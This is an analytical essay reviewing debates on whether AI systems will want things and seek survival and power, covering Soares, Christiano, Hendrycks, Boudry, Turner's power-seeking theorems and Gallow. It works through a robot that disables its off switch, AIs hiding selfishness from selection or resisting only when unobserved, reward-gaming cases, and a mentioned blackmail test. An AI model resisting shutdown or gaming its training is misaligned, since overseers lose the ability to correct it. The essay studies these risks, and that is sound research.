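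Wanting in this sense comes in degrees. In *The Road to Wanting*, another part of the book's online companion, Yudkowsky and Soares begin with a rock that rolls downhill until it lands in a ravine and stays there. A thermostat does better because it keeps a house between 70°F and 74°F in all sorts of weather, but if its thermometer jams at 67°F, it keeps running the heater.

The next example is a digger wasp that the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre studied. The wasp drags a cricket to her burrow, goes inside to inspect the burrow, and comes out to fetch the cricket. Forty times, Fabre moved the cricket a few inches during the inspection, and each time the wasp dragged it back and inspected the burrow again. In another colony of the same species, a wasp stopped inspecting after two or three repetitions and took the cricket straight in.

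The second wasp got past an obstacle that had stopped the first. Yudkowsky and Soares think evolution kept producing animals that act as if they want things because flexible strategies overcome more obstacles than fixed ones. But animals are poor evidence that feeling is unnecessary for pursuing an outcome, because the more flexible ones may also feel more. The thermostat is better evidence, but it can deal with very few obstacles.

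Soares expects far more persistence from machines because of what long tasks require. Suppose a company gives an AI system two years to get a vaccine factory running. A supplier may go bankrupt, an inspector may reject the ventilation, and a flood may close the road. Nobody can list every such obstacle in advance, so a system that only had a list of prepared responses would fail at the first problem not on the list. The system has to work out new responses as problems arise, and they all have to serve the same end, since a system that took up a new project after every setback would never open the factory. So a system that reliably finishes long tasks keeps returning to its target, which is what Soares means by wanting.

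Even in chess, full plans quickly become too long to write down. If a player has to prepare for 30 possible replies at each turn, a plan covering ten turns has 30¹⁰ branches, or about 590 trillion. Soares makes this point about the world in general in an earlier comment, which a reader quotes in the LessWrong discussion of the post. Reality is too large and chaotic to plan for completely in advance, so the planner has to stay involved and respond to what happens.

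Soares calls the link between long tasks and wanting almost tautological, and he is right, because finishing a task whatever gets in the way means bringing about an outcome despite obstacles. This makes the argument hard to refute but also limits what it can establish. It gives good reason to expect a system to persist during a task, but much less reason to expect it to want anything once the task, such as building a factory, is done.

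In a critical review of Soares's post, Byrnes says its main insight is old but important. People worried about AI are relieved that language models do not try hard to achieve long-term goals on their own. The same fact disappoints investors who want an AI that can found and run a company. Developers are working to give the investors what they want, and if they succeed, the people worried about AI will lose their reason for relief.

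### Feelings as one way of doing a job

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a feeling is one way of doing a job, and that a different kind of mind can do the same job in another way. Their main example is the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. On their view, a machine can persist without feeling, which may sound odd because the two come together in people.

In 1989 an interviewer asked Kasparov, then world chess champion, whether a computer would ever hold the title. He called the idea ridiculous and said no machine would ever beat him. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, guess that he thought good chess required intuition and imagination, and that a machine could only follow rigid rules. In February 1996, IBM's Deep Blue sacrificed a pawn in the first game of its match against Kasparov. He called this "a wonderful and extremely human move". The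 sacrifice damaged his pawn structure, and he had believed a computer could not see why that mattered in the long run.

Deep Blue judged each chess position with a fairly crude formula and made up for this by looking ahead through an enormous number of possible continuations. It had no feel for pawn structure, but if a program looks far enough ahead, the long-term harm from weak pawns shows up as bad positions, so the search can find a move that a human player would find by intuition.

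Kasparov lost that game but won the match. He thought he won because he had avoided giving the computer anything concrete to calculate towards, which left it playing aimlessly. So the lack of intuition did hurt Deep Blue in 1996, but by the 1997 match it no longer hurt enough to save Kasparov from losing. Today's best engines, such as Stockfish, combine search with a neural network that evaluates positions without looking ahead, and they play worse without the network.

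Programmers gave later chess engines a substitute for intuition because it improved their play, but nobody has needed to give them a love of the game. A promising young player who lost all desire to win would probably stop improving. Deep Blue played well without any such desire because its way of finding moves never depended on one, so it is a mistake to imagine the machine as a person with a part removed. In *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a human arm stops working without blood, but a robot arm works well without any.

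*Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare* gives the general argument. Different animals often do the same job with unrelated equipment. Mammals grind their food with teeth, for example, while birds use stones they have swallowed. A feeling is also separate from the behaviour that goes with it. The nerves and muscles that force out air in a sneeze are different from whatever produces the sensation, so in principle a body without a brain could sneeze and feel nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that feelings can have effects. The sensation of a sneeze may make someone remark on how odd it was, and the feeling of thinking may help people reflect on their own reasoning. But they doubt that feeling is the only way to get the useful effects.

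A more mathematical example is AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's formula for an ideal agent, which has no term for feeling. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far, and halves a program's weight for each extra binary digit of length. It uses the weighted programs to predict the rewards that would follow each possible action, assuming it will keep choosing well, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward up to a fixed end date.

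AIXI's formula defines excellent planning without any reference to feeling, but nobody can run it, because it would need infinite computing power. A real planner has limited time and may need shortcuts. Fear is one such shortcut, since it makes people jump back from a snake before they have worked out the chance of a bite. But a shortcut need not involve feeling. Deep Blue used a crude scoring formula in place of the moves it had no time to examine.

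None of this rules out machines having feelings. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that most AIs smarter than humans would not be conscious, but they accept that training a system to predict humans could reproduce some of the mechanisms behind human feeling. The argument from effectiveness does not depend on their guess, because it requires only the weaker claim that a machine can steer towards an outcome without feelings.

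### Curiosity and the value of information

Curiosity is a harder case than love of chess because intelligence seems to require it. An agent that never investigated anything would miss facts it needed. In the companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an agent doesn't have to feel curious to investigate, because it can calculate what a piece of information is worth to it.

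Suppose an AI system runs a mining company and has two options. It can reopen an old mine, which will certainly earn 60, or dig a new one, which will earn 100 if there is ore and nothing if there isn't. The chance of ore is 50%. For 5, the system can buy a survey that shows, without error, whether the ore is there.

Without the survey, the new mine is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 on average, so the best choice is the old mine, at 60. With the survey, the system can dig the new mine if there is ore and fall back on the old one if there is not. It then expects

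0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 − 5 = 75.

This is 15 more than it would get without looking, so it orders the survey. It does so without being curious about geology.

The system also uses this calculation to decide when not to survey. The survey adds 20 before its cost, so the system would not pay 25 for it. If the old mine were certain to earn 100, no survey result could improve the system's choice, so it would pay nothing for the survey, though a curious geologist might still want to know what was down there.

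One objection is that people often cannot estimate the benefit of looking into something. Someone who digs up a discoloured patch of ground for no particular reason might find buried treasure that a calculating machine would seem bound to miss. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a machine could learn from past cases that looking into odd things sometimes pays off. If one odd patch in 200 hides something worth 1,000, digging is worth 5 on average, so the machine should dig whenever digging costs less than that. It can correct its estimate of the odds as it goes.

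Evolution built rough estimates of this kind into human curiosity. People are very curious about a strange squawk in the bathroom, but only slightly curious about a discoloured patch of ground. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that these estimates are badly out of date. For example, people enjoy the story that Thor throws lightning bolts and are often bored by the physics of lightning, which is far more useful.

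That is a fair criticism of human curiosity, but calculation may not always be better. Working out the value of every possible investigation takes time, and an instinct to investigate surprising things might save some of it. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that an AI rewarded early in training for exploring could develop instincts of its own. Either method would help the machine discover what it needs to reach its goal, so which one it uses makes little difference to how dangerous it is.

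However, a machine's substitute for a feeling may not have all of that feeling's effects. Boredom stops people from getting stuck in a rut, and a machine can avoid ruts by calculating how long to keep trying new things before settling on the best one it has found. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence whose goal is to eat tasty cheesecake. It spends a million years and an entire galaxy trying every plausible recipe, then turns all the other galaxies it can reach into the best one and eats that forever. The calculation keeps the machine from settling on a recipe too early, but doesn't make it tire of cheesecake. A later section discusses whether tiring of things, like other restraints in human desire, makes people safer.

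### Why an agent without feelings might not choose to have them

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that we shouldn't expect a very intelligent machine to notice how good it is to be happy or curious and give itself those feelings. Their example is a machine that wants only to fill the universe with as many tiny titanium cubes as possible.

The machine considers redesigning itself to pursue happiness. It predicts, correctly, that it would be happy and would never want to change back. It also predicts that it would spend some of its resources on staying happy rather than on making cubes. That would mean fewer cubes, so it decides against the change.

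The machine ranks its options by its present goal, so it doesn't consider whether its future self would approve of a changed goal. People reason in a similar way. If an alien offered you a pill that would make you care about titanium cubes above everything else, you would refuse it, even though you would beg to stay that way once you had taken it.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that giving curiosity to a machine that already calculates the value of information would be like giving people a drug that made them love opening car doors. People open car doors to get into cars, and enjoying it would not help them buy groceries. It might even hinder them, if they kept opening and closing the door instead of driving to the shop.

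The example assumes that the machine would produce fewer cubes if it had feelings. If happiness made it better at producing cubes, it would choose to be happy for the same reason it chooses anything else. Yudkowsky and Soares expect direct calculation to be more efficient than feelings. This is plausible for a machine that needs few resources to calculate, but it is a prediction about engineering and does not follow from the machine having a goal.

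A larger assumption is that the machine has a fixed final goal. It can compare its present design with a happier one because it judges both by which would yield more cubes. Human goals are often less rigid. One commenter on Soares's post says that some, such as being warm and fed, last a lifetime, whereas others come and go like small businesses. An apple pie firm opens when pies are profitable and closes when they are not, without fighting to stay open. The commenter values getting outdoors every day for its own sake, but this desire does not resist change either.

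Another commenter suggests that the pie business is only a means to lasting goals such as money and status. That is true of many businesses, but the wish to be outdoors is less clearly just a means to something else. An agent with many goals like that wish would have no single standard by which to reject a new feeling. It might gradually come to care about happiness, as someone who starts growing tomatoes to save money may come to love gardening. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say in their notes on curiosity that an AI's goals could be messy, change over time and concern its own internal states.

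Their argument is also only about what a machine would choose. A system does not choose how training changes it, just as children do not choose to be curious. If imitating human writing gives a language model something like human feelings, the model will have them whether or not it would have chosen them.

If a machine started out with feelings, the reasoning in the cube example could protect them. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI with a built-in drive to explore might replace it with a more efficient calculation. It might well do so if it saw the drive only as a tool. But if it valued discovery for its own sake, it would expect a future self without that value to make fewer discoveries for their own sake, so it would have the same reason to refuse as the cube machine. By this argument, a machine with a fixed goal is unlikely to add feelings that do not serve that goal, but we can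 infer little from it about which feelings a trained system will have to begin with.

### Machines that only follow instructions

All of this treats machines as having goals, which Fortnow thinks is a mistake. In *Computers Don't Want* he starts from the Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols according to fixed rules. Even this machine can be very hard to predict. Rice's theorem is roughly that no general method can tell from a program's code what its output will be like. Fortnow warns against mistaking this complexity for desire, and says that treating computers as agents "substitutes metaphor for mechanism".

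The warning is sound, but Soares does not infer wanting from complexity. A random number generator is hard to predict but does not steer towards anything, and even an easily predicted thermostat steers a little. The test is whether a system still reaches the same outcome when the obstacles change. Anyone can check this without looking inside the system, and a complete description of its mechanism would not change the result.

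Fortnow's point that training produces goal-like behaviour may explain where a goal came from, but it does not rule out that the system is pursuing one. In *The Road to Wanting*, Yudkowsky and Soares similarly distinguish what Deep Blue did from what its engineers wanted, which was scientific fame and promotion at IBM. Deep Blue had no interest in making them famous, but it was the machine, not the engineers, that searched through the moves and steered the game.

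Several readers of Fortnow's blog asked what human brains do that is so different from what machines do. If a brain also follows simple rules at a low level, then following rules does not rule out desire. *Machine wanting* (2013), a paper in a journal of the history and philosophy of biology, proposes a possible difference. It argues that wants are physical things or events, not ideas or propositions. Pure logic can lead only to another proposition, never to a want, so a machine that ran on pure logic would never be motivated or directed at a goal. The paper adds that goal-directed systems share a particular nested physical structure, which engineers need to understand before they can simulate human behaviour.

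The paper may be right that a proof cannot want anything. But a computer running a chess program is a physical thing too, whose currents and switches cause its moves, and by Soares's test it is directed at checkmate. The argument could still show that machines lack human motivation, but not that they cannot bring about outcomes despite obstacles, because some already do.

### Systems that people can point at something else

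The most serious objection to Soares comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in the discussion of the post. Christiano accepts that machines can pursue outcomes without feeling, but denies that this is the kind of wanting that makes them dangerous. A system may be very good at answering "Which action would get the most of X?" without wanting X. One way to test this is to ask it which action would get the most of Y. If it answers equally well, it may simply be skilled at working out consequences, and the person asking the questions chooses the goal.

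A satnav can pursue a destination skilfully without wanting to reach it. After every wrong turn it finds a new route to the same address, which is the persistence Soares describes. But if the driver enters a different address, it immediately routes to that one instead. Christiano accepts that this can be called wanting, but he says arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to control what an AI wants and unable to discover it by testing. He calls it "sleight of hand" to show that a system wants something in this weak sense and then conclude that it will undermine safety tests.

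Another commenter points out that people can take up almost any goal for a while without devoting their lives to it. An AI assistant could likewise do whatever its user asked without having a larger plan of its own.

A third commenter turned this into a prediction that AI systems would manage long tasks, such as writing books with foreshadowing, without goals that persist from one situation to another. The commenter gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 an AI could write novels that judges, not knowing which was which, would rate above a random novel from an American bookshop at least half the time. If that happened, the commenter was 85% confident that an AI at least as tool-like as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, could do it. Others replied that nobody had said how to measure whether a system is tool-like, which was the point in dispute. A later section considers whether the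 prediction held up.

Logan Zoellner presents Soares with a dilemma about a chess program, which does nothing to stop someone from flipping the board over in the middle of a game. If the program does not want to win, then a machine can make long-term plans without wanting anything. If it does want to win, then we cannot infer anything about how a machine will behave in the real world from the fact that it wants something.

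Soares can accept the second option in part. The program cannot represent a flipped board or a pulled plug as an obstacle, so we learn little from its failure to resist. But the factory system has to deal with suppliers, inspectors and floods, and it must understand and influence people, among other things, to finish its task. The longer and more open-ended the task, the less reassuring the example of the flipped board is.

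The reply to Christiano is that a redirectable system still wants things, and that who controls its target is a separate question. Suppose a model only answers questions, and someone connects it to a simple program that keeps asking it what to do next and carries out each answer. The model may not care about the outcome, but the whole system will still pursue it past one obstacle after another. One commenter describes this as a matter of which parts one counts as the system. A calculator is plainly a tool, but a larger system containing it may not be.

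A system that pursues a bad target does harm whether or not the model inside it would have served a good target equally well. So the argument from effectiveness still holds despite Christiano's objection, since it requires only a system that reliably brings about bad outcomes. But his objection does shift the concern to machines with a persistent target that nobody chose and nobody can change. As long as people can redirect a system, the trouble comes from what they ask for, and they can correct their mistakes.

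Rob Bensinger gives one reason to expect an AI to have goals. People can work out how to destroy the world without wanting to destroy it, but they do so because they want something else, perhaps to answer an interesting question. Similarly, he argues, an AI that could answer a wide range of very hard questions would probably have goals of some kind, and answering questions is unlikely to be the main one. The human example shows that one can plan for an outcome without wanting it. The claim that this ability must come with some deeper goal is harder to support. A satnav plans routes without such a goal, though it answers only one kind of question.

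Soares also claims that a system may pursue something other than what it was trained to pursue. He compares this to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but gave them desires for good food, warm nights and admiring friends. Those desires led to descendants, so the difference was hard to see until people invented contraception. Soares expects an AI's goals to be a similar mix of things that accompanied success in training. He admits that he argues even less for this than for the link between long tasks and wanting, but Christiano also thinks that capable systems are likely to end up wanting something, which he expects to be reward. They disagree more about whether skill at long tasks is evidence that an AI has lasting goals than about whether AIs could acquire such goals.

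An AI system might finish a long task without any part of it wanting the distant result. A company can complete a ten-year project even though most of its employees mainly want to please their managers this month. Similarly, each part of an AI system could aim only at a good next step, while people chose the steps that led to the final outcome. One commenter who makes this comparison accepts that such a system may be less efficient.

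A more cautious design is an oracle, a machine that only answers questions and leaves people to act. It could provide plans for a fusion power station and advice on materials and management. A sceptical commenter objects that an oracle this good would have to anticipate every obstacle, and so might do much the same thinking as an agent, but in simulation.

*Tools want to become agents* raises a different worry, that for many goals the best plan a tool could recommend is "make me into an agent". That may well be true, since a machine that can respond to events has an advantage over one that must wait for the next question. But a tool can recommend a plan without being motivated to see it carried out, and the people who asked could say no. The post's more alarming possibility, that the tool would hide this part of its plan, arises only if the tool already has preferences about what happens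 after it answers.

Byrnes, who thinks Soares's post ignores the real reasons for hope, adds that a machine could want to finish a long task and also want to act with integrity, and that the second want could override the first when they conflict. This happens fairly often in people. Developers would have to give the machine that second want and make it strong enough, because skill at the task will not produce it. Without it, how dangerous the machine is depends largely on what it does when someone tries to change its target. A satnav accepts a new address without resistance, but Soares expects a system that is very good at getting past obstacles to treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle. The next section examines this claim.

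## Whether a machine without evolved drives would still seek survival and power

Almost anyone would try to stop a stranger who planned to kill them. Natural selection explains this reaction, since animals that did not mind dying left fewer descendants. AI systems did not evolve this way, so optimists see no reason why they would mind being switched off.

This version of the argument for hope fills the blank in premise 1 with evolved drives. Its best-known defenders include Pinker, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun. According to Boudry and Friederich's summary in *The Selfish Machine?*, these defenders think that people who expect machines to have drives for dominance are projecting human traits onto them.

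Pinker has joked that one highly advanced form of intelligence, women, evolved without becoming "ruthless conquistadors". The philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes the joke in an essay for Human Progress and adds in a footnote that women still want to stay alive and do not let other people rewrite their goals. So the example may show that intelligence can exist without a taste for conquest, but it is no evidence that intelligence can exist without a wish to survive. An optimist has to look for that evidence in how people make machines.

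### Breeding and natural selection

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that AI systems will be subject to natural selection. He relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must differ, their differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents. AI systems can meet these conditions without DNA, because there are many systems, people copy some more than others, and new ones keep features of old ones.

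Hendrycks expects companies and governments to adopt the most effective AI agents in order to beat their rivals. He thinks these agents will tend to deceive people, seek power and have weak moral constraints, even if nobody intends that. Suppose a company could easily switch off one AI system, but couldn't pay its staff if it switched off another. The second system is more likely to be running a year later, and engineers are more likely to copy it.

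Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but think this tells us little, because breeding cocker spaniels meets them too. They use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats natural selection as a matter of degree. He places each evolving population in a "Darwinian space", whose dimensions measure how closely the population resembles the clearest cases of natural selection.

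In plants and animals, new genetic variety comes largely from rare, random copying errors. Cells with a nucleus generally make no more than one lasting error for every ten billion DNA letters they copy. In AI, engineers may introduce most of the changes on purpose, and Hendrycks doesn't say whether he expects variety to come from errors or from design. Species also mostly change a little at a time, whereas engineers can throw out a design and start again.

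AI systems also inherit traits differently from animals. Animals get nearly all their genes from their parents, so their family tree keeps branching. AI companies borrow ideas from their rivals, which joins branches back together and leaves fewer differences between them for natural selection to act on. This is a difference of degree, since bacteria often swap genes too.

Boudry and Friederich consider intelligent direction the most important dimension. Engineers can partly foresee what a change will do, and they decide which systems to keep. Even if every change were random, the result would depend on who was choosing and what they wanted.

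That is why they compare AI development to domestication. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. Many dog breeds are meek and obedient because breeders killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. AI systems are much more like the dogs. A company decided to build and release GPT-5, rather than GPT-4 producing it by competing in the wild and copying itself.

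According to Boudry and Friederich, Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He shows that AI systems are subject to it in Lewontin's broad sense, which includes breeding, but then predicts selfishness, which is typical of blind selection, where nobody is choosing. The objection is good, because dog breeding is selection in Lewontin's sense but isn't blind. But it doesn't show that AI systems will be safe, and Boudry and Friederich don't claim it does. People have also bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for being deadly.

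Competition might still push companies to choose systems they would rather not have. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete partly on safety, and the security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer over the decades, under strict regulation. They admit that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses, and that even its makers cannot follow much of what goes on inside it. They answer the second worry by noting that farmers bred plants and animals successfully for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes.

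Those farmers could see what they were selecting, though. Darwin noted that people can act only on "external and visible characters". A breeder can remove dogs that bite but not dogs that would bite only in situations that never arise on the farm. Boudry and Friederich discuss an AI that understands how people are selecting it and hides its selfishness. They object that such an AI would already have to be selfish, which makes the argument circular. This is a fair reply to Hendrycks, who is trying to explain where the selfishness comes from, but it doesn't answer someone who thinks the selfishness has another source.

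Breeders can also favour a trait without meaning to. Just as a farmer has no use for a sheepdog that gives up whenever the sheep scatter, a company has little use for an AI agent that gives up at the first obstacle. If Soares is right that skill at getting past obstacles carries over to attempts at shutdown, developers could end up with systems that resist shutdown while selecting only for usefulness. The comparison with dogs does not settle whether he is right, because that depends on what an agent's goals give it reason to do.

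Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AI systems went feral, copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing power and money. They expect blind selection to favour systems that resist being switched off. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos imagines a walled park in which millions of robots fight for control of a factory, and the winners use it to make more robots like themselves. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, Boudry discusses a paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, who make a similar distinction between "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios. They warn that AI able to evolve could be dangerous long before it reached human intelligence. Boudry thinks such AI is further off than they suggest, but in his essay for Human Progress he says people should probably ban self-replicating AI. His optimism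 therefore depends on people keeping control of which systems get copied.

### Can a narrow goal grow into a broad one?

In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, Jebari and Lundborg give a different reason for hope. They argue that a machine with narrow desires cannot develop broad ones by itself, however intelligent it becomes. They are disputing Bostrom's suggestion that a system built only to search for solutions might spontaneously turn into an agent.

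Jebari and Lundborg call a desire "productive" to the extent that it can direct behaviour in many different situations. A rabbit's hunger is productive because, together with the belief that there is salad nearby, it produces a desire to eat the salad, and tomorrow it may produce a desire to eat something else. A thermostat's only desire, if it has one, is to send a signal when its thermometer reaches a certain reading, and that desire produces no others. AlphaZero wants to get the pieces on a digital board into a winning position, but Jebari and Lundborg deny that it wants to win chess matches, because a program that wanted that, and knew enough about the world, would try to persuade people to play against it.

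The argument goes like this:

1. An agent can gain new beliefs by observing the world. You can find out whether it is raining by looking out of the window.
2. Observation alone cannot give it new desires. Looking out of the window won't make you want rain unless you already want something that rain would help with. Otherwise a new desire has to come from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection.
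3. A desire that an agent derives from another desire is never more productive than the original. AlphaZero's desire to win a game can produce a desire to move a pawn, but a desire to move a pawn cannot produce a desire to win the game.
4. So a machine that has only narrow desires will never acquire broad ones by itself.

The third step is doubtful, because a goal that concerns only a chessboard may still require actions elsewhere. If AlphaZero knew about its plug and could protect it, doing so would help it reach a winning position. Jebari and Lundborg accept this kind of reasoning for a machine that wants to make paperclips. They say such a machine might want to get rid of people once it believed that people would interfere.

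Jebari and Lundborg would probably reply that AlphaZero's desire covers only moves on the board, so no belief about being unplugged could engage it. The physicist Max Tegmark describes a game in which a computer steers a character that earns points by saving sheep and can be killed by a wolf. He says that the computer learns to value survival. Jebari and Lundborg similarly answer that it has learned only which sequence of left, right, up and down earns the most points, and that it would not avoid a different predator. This is a plausible account of such a simple program, but it gives no reason to think that a system with richer beliefs would be limited in the same way.

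The second step also leaves a large gap, since training is an outside influence. Jebari and Lundborg describe an imaginary system called Iron Ore AI, which wants to produce iron and seems harmless because it knows so little. As it learns more, it discovers that there is ore under people's towns and begins to plan how to remove them. They think that only someone who wanted to build a general agent would make such a machine. That may be true, but many companies now want general agents that can carry out almost any task. The argument gives good reason not to worry that a chess engine will decide to take over the world, but it is much less reassuring about a system built to run a business.

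### The robot and the coffee

The main reply to the optimists is instrumental convergence, the argument that an agent with a broad goal and no evolved drives would still try to survive, because survival would help it achieve its goal. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that AIs would have a strong drive towards self-preservation "unless they are explicitly constructed otherwise". Besides survival, Bostrom's list of widely useful instrumental goals includes keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring more resources.

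Suppose a robot has to carry coffee from a café to an office and values nothing except the coffee's arrival. It has an off switch, and there is a 10% chance that an authorized person will press it on the way. If the robot leaves the switch alone, the chance of delivery is therefore 90%. If it disables the switch, nobody can stop it, but there is a 2% chance that it will spill the coffee while doing so. The chance of delivery is then 98%, so the robot disables the switch.

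The robot is not afraid of anything, and it would treat a locked door in much the same way as an attempt to shut it down. So premise 1 is false if it means that only a creature with evolved drives would resist shutdown.

Now change the goal so that an authorised shutdown counts for as much as a delivered coffee. If the robot leaves the switch alone, it gets

0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 1 = 1.00.

Disabling the switch still gives 0.98, because the robot may spill the coffee and nobody can shut it down. It therefore leaves the switch alone. Shutdown doesn't have to count for quite as much as delivery. If shutdown is worth *v*, the robot leaves the switch alone whenever 0.90 + 0.10*v* > 0.98, or *v* > 0.8.

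Boudry makes a proposal of this kind in his essay for Human Progress. He thinks the argument from instrumental convergence treats machine goals too much like animal goals, which persist in every situation. In his view, people should give machines goals that are "conditional and time-bounded", so that a machine pursues its task only while it is running and is always open to new instructions. He also suggests a rule that sets the machine's reward to zero if it resists shutdown in any way.

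| What the robot's goal rewards | Leaves the switch alone | Disables the switch | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered coffee only | 0.90 | 0.98 | Disables it |
| Delivered coffee or authorised shutdown | 1.00 | 0.98 | Leaves it alone |
| Delivered coffee, but zero for any resistance | 0.90 | 0 | Leaves it alone |

A time limit on the goal helps less. A robot that must deliver coffee by three o'clock would still fail if it were shut down at ten to three, so it has the same reason to disable its off switch. The deadline only removes its reason to prepare for the distant future, for example by buying up coffee plantations.

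The phrase "only while you are running" also needs careful definition. If the robot scores a shutdown as zero, the phrase changes nothing. If it instead ignores the cases in which someone switches it off, it leaves the switch alone, because delivery is then certain, whereas disabling the switch gives only a 98% chance of delivery. Rewarding shutdown creates another problem. If the walk to the office carried any risk of a spill, a robot with the second goal in the table could do better by provoking someone into switching it off. The engineers would have to exclude shutdowns that the robot caused from the reward.

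These are problems of design, and the example supports Boudry's main claim. A machine need not resist shutdown just because it is intelligent or plans ahead. It resists when its goal gives too little weight to shutdown and resisting is easy enough. Omohundro's "unless" already allows for this, so the two sides disagree more about which goals machines will have than about logic.

### Getting the right goal into the machine

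Boudry writes as though engineers could simply add a condition to a machine's goal. They can if the goal is written in the machine's program. In a trained system, however, a penalty for resisting shutdown discourages only the resistance that people notice during training. The system might learn never to resist, or it might learn not to resist when people are likely to find out.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad describes several systems that did not learn what their trainers intended. One earned points for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, so it put a bucket over its head. Its trainers had rewarded this behavior without meaning to. Another system, trained to open chests with keys, came to value the keys too. When it was put somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests, because the goal it had learned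 matched its trainers' goal only while keys were scarce.

Thorstad thinks that such mistakes will become less likely and less extreme as systems grow more capable and train on a wider range of material. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused, for sensible reasons. This is decent evidence that a language model can tell a reasonable reading of an instruction from a disastrous one, which the key-collecting system could not do. It is weaker evidence about what the model would do if it had the power to act, because a model, like a person, might know the right answer and not act on it.

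So conditional goals would work if engineers could install them, but the example can't show whether training installs them. A later section covers tests of current systems, including a simulation in which a model resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. Boudry interprets that behavior as role-play.

### How far the thesis holds

The coffee example involves one goal and one decision, but Bostrom's thesis covers a wide range of both. Several researchers have tried to work out mathematically how much of the thesis is true.

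Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, modelled an agent that moves between states, each of which carries a fixed reward. A number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent cares about later rewards, and an agent with γ close to 1 is very patient. They assume that the agent always acts in the best possible way for its rewards. They define the power of a state *s* as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible sets of rewards:

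Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*\*(*s*, γ) is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from *s*, with later rewards counting for less. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for already being in *s*, because the agent can't change it. The fraction at the front converts the total into an average per step.

Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is the average reward, 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers. More options give an agent more power in this sense.

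Turner and colleagues also prove that, in many environments, most reward functions make it best to keep options open. For example, suppose a patient agent can either shut down or go to one of two rooms and stay there. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three endings in six ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, and in the other four the agent does best by staying on. With 99 rooms instead of two, shutdown would be best in 1% of the possible assignments. From results like this, they conclude that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They conjecture that patient agents would also tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

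Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity, and that Turner and colleagues offer only a conjecture to connect the two. He also objects that power as they define it is compatible with harmless goals, since an agent that wanted to save whales would want to be in a good position to save them.

Next, he imagines engineers replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can never leave. In each state, the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, so engineers could then make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would regard all the states in Dreamland as much the same, then counting states was already a poor guide to what the agent would do.

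Finally, Thorstad argues that what an agent would do with different values is weak evidence of what it will do with the values it has. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. He could also commit many other crimes against her, so most ways of reassigning his values among the possible outcomes would make him prefer a crime. But this doesn't make him likely to commit one, because his upbringing and moral learning did not assign his values at random.

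The last two objections are strong against any argument that infers the probability of a dangerous goal directly from the number of possible goals. They don't affect the coffee robot example, because the robot's choice followed from the goal it had. The theorems still show that an optimal agent will often do better by staying on, unless its rewards favour shutdown. They don't show how often training produces such agents, and Turner and colleagues say they leave the step from optimal agents to trained ones for future work.

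### Random desires

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* distinguishes between what is useful to have and what is worth pursuing, a distinction that Bostrom's definition blurs. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values his time more and would probably fail. Similarly, more computing power might help an AI without being worth what it would take to get. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* adds that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. The coffee example assumed that an action promotes a goal by making it more probable, which is one such account.

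Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assumes that we know nothing about what she wants. He treats her desires as a random sample from all possible desires, and assumes that how much she values one possible world is independent of how much she values another. Then he asks whether she is more likely than chance to choose certain kinds of action. If she has four options, for example, the probability of choosing each one by chance is one quarter.

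He finds three biases. Sia is more likely than chance to make choices that leave less to luck, that preserve her present desires, and that give her more choices later. He does not find a general bias towards survival, greater intelligence, new technology or resources. If all she wants is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, for instance, stopping to improve her own mind would delay the milk. The biases can also conflict. In an online discussion of the paper, Gallow explains that a choice that opens up more options may make the future less predictable, and that he does not know which bias would be stronger. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler reject part of what Gallow grants to Bostrom. They argue that rationality about means does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

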